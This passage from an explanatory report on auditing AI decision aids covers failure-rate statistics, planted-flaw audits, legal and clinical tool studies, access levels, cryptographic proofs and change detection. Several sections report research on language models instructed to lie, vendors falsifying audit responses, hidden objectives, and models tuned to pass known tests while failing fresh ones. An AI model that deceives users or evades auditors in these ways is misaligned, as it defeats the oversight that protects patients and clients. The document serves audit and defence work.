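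A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a serious fault that affects a small group. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the aid wrongly subtracts 10 points from the scores of 1 percent of patients, missing this fault lowers the surrogate's R² by less than 0.01. The assessor should therefore also look for groups in which the surrogate and the aid disagree.

### How many queries are enough

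If an aid fails k of n independent tests, the best estimate of its failure rate is p = k/n. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 12 failures in 200 tests, the estimated failure rate is 6 percent, and the interval runs from about 3 to 9 percent. The formula is unreliable when there are few failures. If there are none, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the aid is certain never to fail.

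A different calculation covers that case. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor looks for the largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean tests, the assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 clean tests. One failure in 300 raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. The approximation is too rough for very small samples, but the exact equation still works. By that equation, the two chatbots that recognised all five emergencies could still miss up to 45 percent of such cases.

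Both calculations require independent tests, but variants of the same case are usually not independent. A common correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per case and ρ is the correlation between results for the same case. If the variants of each case always pass or fail together, ρ is 1 and each case counts as one test.

This matters for the most widely quoted result about ChatGPT Health, that it sent 52 percent of emergencies to less urgent care. The figure comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool failed in 15 and 13 of 16 responses to the asthma vignettes, and in 5 and 0 of 16 to the diabetes ones. With the correction, the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent tests, and the confidence interval runs from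 roughly 20 to 80 percent. The tool clearly mishandled that asthma patient, but the data are little help in estimating how often it misses emergencies in general.

The 3/n rule also gives no bound for cases unlike those tested. It bounds p, the chance of failure for a case drawn at random from a particular source, and p can differ between sources. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and found no failures in 128 responses. Even if those responses had been independent, the bound of about 2 percent would have applied only to textbook emergencies. The same tool, tested over the same period, failed on most versions of the asthma vignettes.

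The best way to choose test cases is to draw them at random from the deployer's own recent cases. An assessor who adds extra cases of a rare type can calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying each type's failure rate by its share of real use and adding the results. Cases chosen because they looked difficult are useful for finding faults, but the assessor cannot use them to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Any bound on the failure rate applies only to the version of the aid that the assessor tested.

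### A blinded test with planted flaws

An assessor who queries an aid and finds no fault needs to know whether the method would have revealed one if there were one. Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* by planting faults and having an AI model look for them.

The researchers used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict two outcomes six months after a stroke: death, and death or dependency. This gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in each copy, adding 24 flawed models for a total of 32.

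The models output log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. Lowering the log-odds by 1.0 reduces a 50 percent risk to 27 percent, so most of the planted flaws were large.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in separate sessions, using a tool that returned only the model's predictions for the patients Astra entered. A typical audit took 16 minutes. Astra was not told in the prompt that any model contained a planted flaw. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the audits before the first run, and a program applied them.

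| Planted flaw | Example | Audits that found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Risk factor reversed | Older age lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps when systolic blood pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 percent. Each model was audited three times, and the three audits always agreed, so the 72 audits amount to 24 independent tests and the confidence interval runs from 80 to 99 percent. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

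The auditor also wrote a surrogate for each model. These surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for standard surrogates that the researchers fitted. But the auditor's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, while the standard ones had 42, so a doctor could not understand one at a glance.

The auditor's lists of problems were much less reliable than one would expect from its detection rate. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the preset check, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10 percent to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real but smaller than the check's threshold, such as a minor step in a model built from steps. About 15 percent of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

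In an ordinary audit, nobody knows beforehand whether the aid is flawed. When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those. A hospital that acted on the first item would therefore often try to fix something that was not wrong. The reports are better used as suggestions, which a program can check with further queries before a person spends time on them.

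Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to search for the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three types of flaw, gave the script a list of established risk factors and had it measure problems in the same way as the check. The prompt for GPT-6 Astra named the same three types but did not include the list or a search method. The experiment therefore shows that queries can find large faults of a known type, but not how often either method would find a fault that nobody had thought to describe.

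All 32 models came from one dataset, which is public and well studied, and the auditor knew what every input meant. A commercial aid may return a rounded score instead of exact log-odds, take hundreds of inputs or limit the number of queries. Each of these would make the search harder, so an assessor can't promise a hospital a 96 percent detection rate. An assessor can measure the rate for a particular method by repeating the experiment, planting flaws in models built from the hospital's own data.

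### Aids that write text

Many newer aids answer questions in prose, which complicates testing. Such an aid may answer the same question differently each time, and someone has to judge whether each answer is right.

Testers can account for varying answers by asking each question several times, in a new conversation each time. If an error occurs in one attempt out of five, a single query will miss it 80 percent of the time, and testers need 14 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition shows how consistently the aid answers a question, but it does not replace asking a wider range of questions.

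Experts then grade the answers, ideally without knowing which product wrote them. Blinding takes some work because a product's layout and the sources it cites can reveal which one it is. If the assessor removes the citations, the graders can't check them. A second expert should independently grade at least a sample of the answers. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

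Even a fairly small grading error can distort a low failure rate. Suppose that 5 percent of an aid's answers are wrong. A grader who catches 80 percent of the wrong answers, but also marks 5 percent of the good ones as wrong, will report a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 9 percent. If a more careful review of a sample shows how often the grader makes each mistake, the assessor can correct the result:

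True rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The wording of the question and the required form of the answer also affect the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, after the ChatGPT Health study had required the tool to choose one of four letters. Using their own asthma emergency case, they tested five general models, each 25 times with free answers and 25 times with a choice of letters. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time when it could answer freely, but only four times when it had to choose a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recommended it every time in free answers, but never when choosing a letter. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

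The effect was reversed for the original study's four emergency vignettes. Six models chose too little urgency in 17 percent of responses under the original format, but in 50 percent when they answered patient-style messages freely. In all of the free-text failures, the model advised getting care the same day. The scale has no same-day level, and the graders scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results cannot establish that its score was wrong. But the results do show that an assessor should try more than one format, including the one that real users see, before attributing a failure to the aid.

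Two language models graded the answers in that experiment, which made it affordable to mark thousands of them. Their grades differed on 11.5 percent of the free-text answers to the patient-style messages. A physician then labelled 24 answers, chosen to include many hard ones, and often disagreed with both graders. On a second look, most of these disagreements were about what the right advice was, not what the tested model had advised. Reading the answers more carefully won't settle that kind of dispute, so experts need to agree on the answer key first.

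### The Stanford study of legal research tools

In 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale used these methods to test commercial products whose vendors had made strong claims. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The products search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them before testing, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand because LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access.

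An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no sources. A grader who had not seen the first labels marked 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 |
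| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |

With 202 questions, the confidence interval for the hallucination rate is roughly 12 to 22 percent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 40 percent for Westlaw's tool. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only complete answers. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two appear equally reliable in the last column mainly because Ask Practical Law AI gave no answer, or an unsupported one, to so many questions.

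Many of the errors would be hard to notice. One answer from Westlaw's tool described the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a judge who never existed, it linked to a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis could call that citation "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a real document.

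Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test its Westlaw tool, AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only the company's other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches its practice guides. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters then complained that the researchers had used the wrong product and gave them access to AI-Assisted Research. On the same questions, AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

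LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", and that a new version, released just after the tests, dealt with many of the problems. But its website promoted the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as its rival's product.

After the second round of tests, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters wrote that AI-Assisted Research was about 90 percent accurate in the company's internal tests, and that the researchers had included types of question that customers rarely ask. This is a fair objection to using the study's rates as an estimate for ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues say they did not intend the rates to be used that way, since only the vendors know what customers ask. They were testing whether the tools had eliminated hallucinations, and any reasonable set of legal questions will do for that.

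However, the mix of questions probably does not explain the whole gap between 42 and 90 percent. The tools were generally most accurate on the least natural questions, those with a false assumption, so leaving these out would lower their scores. The two sides may also have meant different things by "accurate". Dahn's article describes how lawyers graded the answers but gives neither the questions nor a definition, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

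The rates are for products from the spring of 2024 and should not guide a purchase today. The journal version, which LLRX (2026) summarises, came out in April 2025, a year after most of the tests. Under New York guidance, lawyers should understand the limits of their AI tools, but Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that existing studies measure only how often the tools fail, not how serious the errors are or how easily a reviewer would catch them. Graders could record both for each error with little extra work.

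### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

The testing company Vals AI published a larger comparison, *VLAIR*, in October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and Vals AI submitted each question at least three times to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing its source. The specialist products were 78 to 81 percent accurate, and ChatGPT 80 percent. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products received 74 to 78 percent, and practising lawyers working without generative AI 69 percent.

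For these results, Vals AI tested products only with the vendor's approval, let vendors withdraw before publication, and had at least one of them as a customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an untested product would do as well as the tested ones. Thomson Reuters (2026) has since described its own benchmark, CoCoBench, but a vendor's test is no substitute for an independent one.

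In medicine, the largest recent comparison is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It tested OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for doctors, against three general models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer in 45 percent of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5's in 15 percent, and rated the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also did better than the other two models.

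The authors have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and collected the data. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 149 completed the evaluation. The median time for a comparison was about two minutes, which leaves little time to look anything up. In the main analysis, the physicians rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations. Most importantly, the study gives no failure rate for any of the systems, because a doctor may prefer one answer to another when both are right or both are dangerously wrong.

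Feng and colleagues also had the three general models grade the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, although the physicians had placed it last. Combining the three models' grades did not help, since the joint rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians'. An assessor should therefore check an AI grader against experts on a sample of answers, and should not let a model grade its own work.

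An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion, with general models beating OpenEvidence on several measures. Its questions came from users of a hospital's or company's internal version of ChatGPT, while the newer study's came from users of OpenEvidence. In each study, the type of product whose users supplied the questions performed better. Doctors may well ask different tools different kinds of question, which could explain the opposite results, but the studies also used different graders and scoring methods.

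A hospital or law firm can avoid much of this problem by drawing test questions at random from those in its own files that its experts have already answered. If a tool gets 10 of 100 such questions wrong, its failure rate for that kind of work is probably between about 6 and 17 percent. That range is narrow enough to show that someone must check every answer, but too wide to choose between two tools whose error rates differ by a few points.

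## What outputs alone cannot show

Auditors who use recorded outcomes or designed queries judge an aid by its outputs. Researchers disagree about how much this leaves out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit also needs the model's internals and the records of its development. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum and argues that any further access should depend on the hypothesis the auditor wants to test.

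### The dispute over black-box audits

An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For example, if an assessor knows that a readmission score is a constant plus a weighted sum of 30 inputs, 31 well-chosen queries are enough to work out the whole formula and predict every other score. If the score could follow any rule, even a million queries would not rule out an absurd result for the next patient. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit on how often such results occur among patients from the same source as the test cases, but would not identify the patients affected.

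Casper and colleagues also object that an outside tester cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter that replaced a harmful one. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. Another of their examples is a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only produce examples of this. An auditor who could inspect the model's internals and found no trace of the user's politics would have stronger evidence that politics made no difference. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly in this way.

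Cen and Alur point out three advantages of black-box tests: the auditor chooses the query, so the result clearly comes from the system; the same test works on different kinds of model; and the vendor reveals no trade secrets. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, and decides what risk of a false accusation is acceptable. The auditor can then work out how much evidence would overturn the presumption and what access is needed to get it.

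The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The remaining disagreement is largely empirical and concerns how much extra access improves the answer to a particular audit question.

### An experiment with access, queries and computing capacity

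In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this for three audit tasks. They trained neural networks, called probes, to answer each audit question from whatever the auditor can see, and varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

| | Fairness gap | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
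| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Does this response really belong to this query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Lowest level of access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

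The next level of access added the raw score or, for a language model, the word probabilities. Higher levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

Access to the model's internals did little to improve estimates of the fairness gap. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to internals reduced it by 1 to 3. A small benefit from access is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs.

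An assessor with an account on a real aid could run far more than 100 queries. With 5,000 invented patients in each group, the margin of error on the gap is at most about 2 percentage points. However, this kind of fairness gap compares only predictions. The COMPAS dispute was about error rates, which also depend on who went on to reoffend, and even unlimited access to the model would not provide that information.

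In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. To make this hard to detect, Goyal and colleagues chose a similar input for which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. When the probe was given only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average across all query numbers and probe sizes, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.69, although it includes some very small probes and samples.

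The simulated developer also faithfully reported the internals for the substituted input. A real vendor that falsified responses might falsify the internals too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, since many layers would have to be consistent with one another.

For the third task, they used transcripts in which a language model had to say whether a statement was true. Some of the models' instructions told them to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right. The AUROCs, averaged over the four models, were:

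| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. After the first layer, each additional layer given to the probe raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average. With only the reply text, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of one model may not suit another.

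The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who stated a harmful purpose, and contradicting an established self-description. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models were no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made results on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

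An assessor therefore cannot promise an AUROC of 0.99 for an aid that may mislead its users in some other way. A lie detector also might not catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies in legal research tools and clinical chatbots.

### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues plotted curves connecting combinations of resources that gave the same audit quality. Where a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. This works when the outputs contain the information the auditor wants but are noisy, because more queries average out the noise. It fails when the outputs lack that information. For example, a single yes-or-no prediction does not show which input produced it, and training the probe on more such predictions does not change that.

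Other experiments also give mixed results. In the stroke study with planted flaws, an AI auditor found nearly all of them from the models' predictions alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

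Black-box access is enough to measure a gap in predictions, so the claim that it is insufficient is too broad. It is, however, a poor basis for deciding whether a vendor has falsified individual responses. Before requesting more access, an assessor can consider whether the suspected fault would change the outputs. If it would not, more queries of the same kind would waste money.

The pattern matters more than the exact figures, because the first two tasks used synthetic data and small classifiers with five inputs, and a better audit method might achieve more with the same resources.

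### Rare faults and missing answers

Some faults appear only under a combination of conditions. Suppose an aid takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and the assessor sets them at random. A fault that needs three particular values will appear in one query out of eight, on average. If it needs ten, it will appear in one out of 1,024, and the assessor must run about 3,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it needs twenty, the assessor must run about three million queries for the same chance.

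Doctors can make the search easier by saying which combinations are common or dangerous. Their knowledge helps little if the trigger is arbitrary, as it could be if a supplier hid a fault on purpose. The assessor's report should therefore list the combinations tested and the failure rates ruled out, and should not say that the aid has no hidden faults.

An answer can also be wrong because of something it leaves out. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a missed precedent the court must follow. A reader can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in the answer shows that a case is missing, so the reader would have to repeat the research to find it. One New York judge called AI-generated filings that ignore binding appellate decisions a major problem. An assessor can measure omissions by asking experts to list the leading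 cases before anyone runs the tool, then counting how many of those cases the tool finds.

### Making tests resemble ordinary use

An aid may perform differently in a test than in ordinary use. The test account may have different settings, the invented cases may be tidier than real records, or the vendor may have tuned the model to a familiar set of questions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model can score over 99 percent on a test set its developer knew beforehand and under 30 percent on fresh cases of the same kind. The assessor does not need to know which of these is the cause, because the same precautions help with all of them.

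The test data should be independent of the model and its training data, as Luck and colleagues recommend, and the vendor should freeze the model before gaining access to the data. If the aid runs on the vendor's servers, every query exposes a test case to the vendor, so an assessor who plans to test again should hold some cases back or collect new ones.

Test cases should look like real ones. The assessor can start from the deployer's recent records, changing the identifying details but keeping the missing values, abbreviations and odd timings. The assessor can then mix these cases with real ones and train a simple classifier to distinguish them. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier could not tell them apart. If the AUROC is high, the assessor can check which inputs the classifier relied on to find what needs fixing.

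The tests should also be unannounced. The assessor can submit cases through an ordinary user's account, at the usual times and pace. The deployer must agree to this and keep a list of the invented patients so that nurses don't try to telephone them. If the contract requires notice of testing, the deployer can try to negotiate a testing window of several months instead of a fixed date.

Finally, the assessor should compare test results with production logs, the records of the aid's outputs in daily work. Suppose the assessor submits the inputs from 300 recent logged cases through the test account. If the aid always gives the same output for the same input, and all 300 outputs match, the 3/n rule implies that the test account gives a different result in fewer than about 1 percent of such cases. A mismatch does not prove bad faith, because the log may lack one of the inputs or the vendor may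 have updated the aid since the case was logged.

The comparison is less precise for aids that write text. Their answers vary even when the source is the same, so the assessor has to compare error rates from blind grading instead. With 300 answers from each source and an error rate of about 10 percent, only a difference of roughly 5 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

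This check can expose some of the falsified responses that the probes missed. If a vendor improves only the answers it sends to the test account, those answers will no longer match the logs. If it treats both accounts alike, the test results at least represent what users receive.

### What a cooperative organisation can show

Some important facts about an aid never appear in its outputs, such as why the organisation wanted it and whether anyone consulted the people who would use it. Kim and colleagues developed an assurance prototype at Carnegie Mellon University to find such facts. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The questions cover everything from the original case for building the aid to monitoring after deployment. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documentation.

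The assessor then grades this material using a maturity matrix. Each row covers one topic, such as whether the aid fits the organisation's existing work, and has four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor grades the process separately from its outcome, since a team may plan carefully and still build something that does not fit. In the final report, the whole system receives one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which lets the assessor report that evidence was missing without implying that the aid is good or bad.

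Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, and their interviews pointed to problems that no set of queries would have revealed. The first system was a large company's tool for tagging business documents. Interviews with four employees suggested that leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible. The developers had hardly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The team interviewed seven people about the second system, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. One user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people seeking housing, but had no way to get it.

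The pilots tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not check whether the method assesses outcomes well. They also do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. The six outside experts they interviewed mostly thought the method was sound, but one could not imagine any of their former employers agreeing to third-party assurance.

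If the vendor refuses to take part, the hospital in the readmission example can still use about half of the interviews. Its managers, nurses and patients can explain why the hospital bought the score and how staff use it. Only the vendor's staff can explain why they chose the training data or what went wrong in earlier versions.

Williams warns of the opposite mistake, accepting good procedure as a substitute for evidence. Guidance from New York's courts and bar associations relies on training, checklists and careful review because the error rates that lawyers need do not exist. An assessor who finds that a vendor has excellent procedures should still ask how often the aid is wrong.

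### Proofs and secure hardware

A vendor that will not show its model to anyone may still agree to prove something about it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the model's weights. The commitment does not reveal the weights, but in practice the vendor cannot later match it to a different model. The vendor can then give a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a lender that must prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The probes could not settle a similar question from yes-or-no predictions.

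Proofs can also cover how a vendor made its model. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the vendor commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later request further checks.

Such proofs are now possible for language models but take a lot of computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a response came from the model the provider committed to. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at about 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the prompt. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A typical risk score needs far less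 calculation than a language model, so proofs for it should be much cheaper.

The assessor must check what a proof covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg's own system covers the whole reply, but its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a secret model. It also works only with an integer version of the model. On a standard text, that version's preferred next token matched the original's at 86 percent of positions, so the assessor would have to test the integer version rather than the original.

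A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right. The models that scored so differently on known and fresh cases were built to attack certification schemes of this kind. An assessor who receives proofs therefore still needs independent test data.

Secure hardware can also keep secrets during an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The auditor loads encrypted tests into it and the vendor loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the results with a signature that ties them to that model and test set. Users can later check that their answers come from the same model.

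In the prototype, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Not using a graphics processor multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a graphics processor could cost as little as five times the normal amount. Some commercial services already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies the idea to public grants, describes a Microsoft service that lets outsiders check which versions of a model and its instructions have been approved.

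Secure hardware requires everyone to trust its manufacturer. Song notes that this includes trusting the manufacturer's secret keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to attacks that extract information indirectly. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and a breach of any one enclave could leak them.

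Both methods need the help of whoever runs the model, who may not be the company that developed it. If an aid uses an openly released model, anyone can recalculate Solberg's commitment from the public weights. A hospital could then ask its hosting company to prove it is running that model, even if the developer has gone out of business.

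## Detecting unannounced changes

An assessment describes one version of an aid, using data from one source about one group of people. The vendor may later update the aid without telling users, or replace the underlying model with a cheaper one. The hospital may switch to a laboratory that reports a blood test in different units. The patients may also change, for example when a nearby hospital closes its cancer ward. After any of these changes, the error rates measured in the assessment may no longer apply.

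Vendors do not always know that their own systems have changed. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding out what changed

The most useful tool is a fixed set of test inputs. On the day of the assessment, the assessor enters 300 invented patients into the readmission aid and stores the scores, then enters them again every week. If the aid always gives the same output for the same input, a single different score proves the aid has changed. By the 3/n rule, an update that changes the scores of 1 percent of such patients has about a 95 percent chance of changing at least one of the 300 stored scores.

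The assessor should move every date in an invented patient's record forward before each run, or the scores will change even though the aid has not. A patient with a fixed date of birth gets older between runs, and last March's admission eventually drops out of "admissions in the past year".

To check the data feed, the assessor can also create the same patients in the hospital's record system, so that their data reach the aid by the usual route. Combining the two tests with data on real patients separates the main causes:

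| What changed | Test patients entered directly | Test patients entered through the record system | Recent real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid | Scores change | Scores change | Scores may shift although the inputs look the same |
| The data feed | Scores stay the same | Scores change | One or more inputs jump on a particular day |
| The population | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Inputs shift, often gradually |
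| The link between inputs and outcomes | Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Inputs look the same, but the error rate changes |

The last row covers events such as a new treatment that keeps more patients out of hospital. The aid computes what it did before, but its predictions no longer match patients' outcomes, and detecting this requires outcome data.

An aid and its patients may both change in the same year. To separate the two effects, the assessor can run last year's logged cases through this year's aid. Suppose the old aid had an AUROC of 0.74 on last year's patients, and the new one has 0.73 on those same patients and 0.66 on this year's. Of the total fall of 0.08, the update then accounts for 0.01 and the change in patients (or in their data) for 0.07.

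### Comparing samples of text

An aid that writes text can answer the same question differently even when the aid hasn't changed, so one changed answer proves nothing. The assessor has to collect several answers to each test question and use a two-sample test to check whether the old and new answers could have come from the same distribution.

A common measure for it is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar two answers from the same sample are, on average, with how similar an old answer is to a new one:

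MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two old answers, y and y′ are two new ones, and the kernel k measures how similar two answers are. If nothing has changed, the three averages differ only by chance, so the result is close to zero.

For a yes-or-no question, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. If an aid's answer used to be yes 90 percent of the time and is now yes 60 percent of the time, two old answers match with probability 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.58. MMD² is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18.

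To test whether chance could explain a result, the assessor pools all the answers, shuffles them into two groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If only 1 percent of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this test to check whether companies hosting Meta's open Llama models were running the published weights. The kernel counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts from Wikipedia and 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting an altered model. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

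They then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. Some differed as much as if the company had used another model. The MMD was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding task, so a difference did not necessarily mean worse answers. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

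### Substituted models

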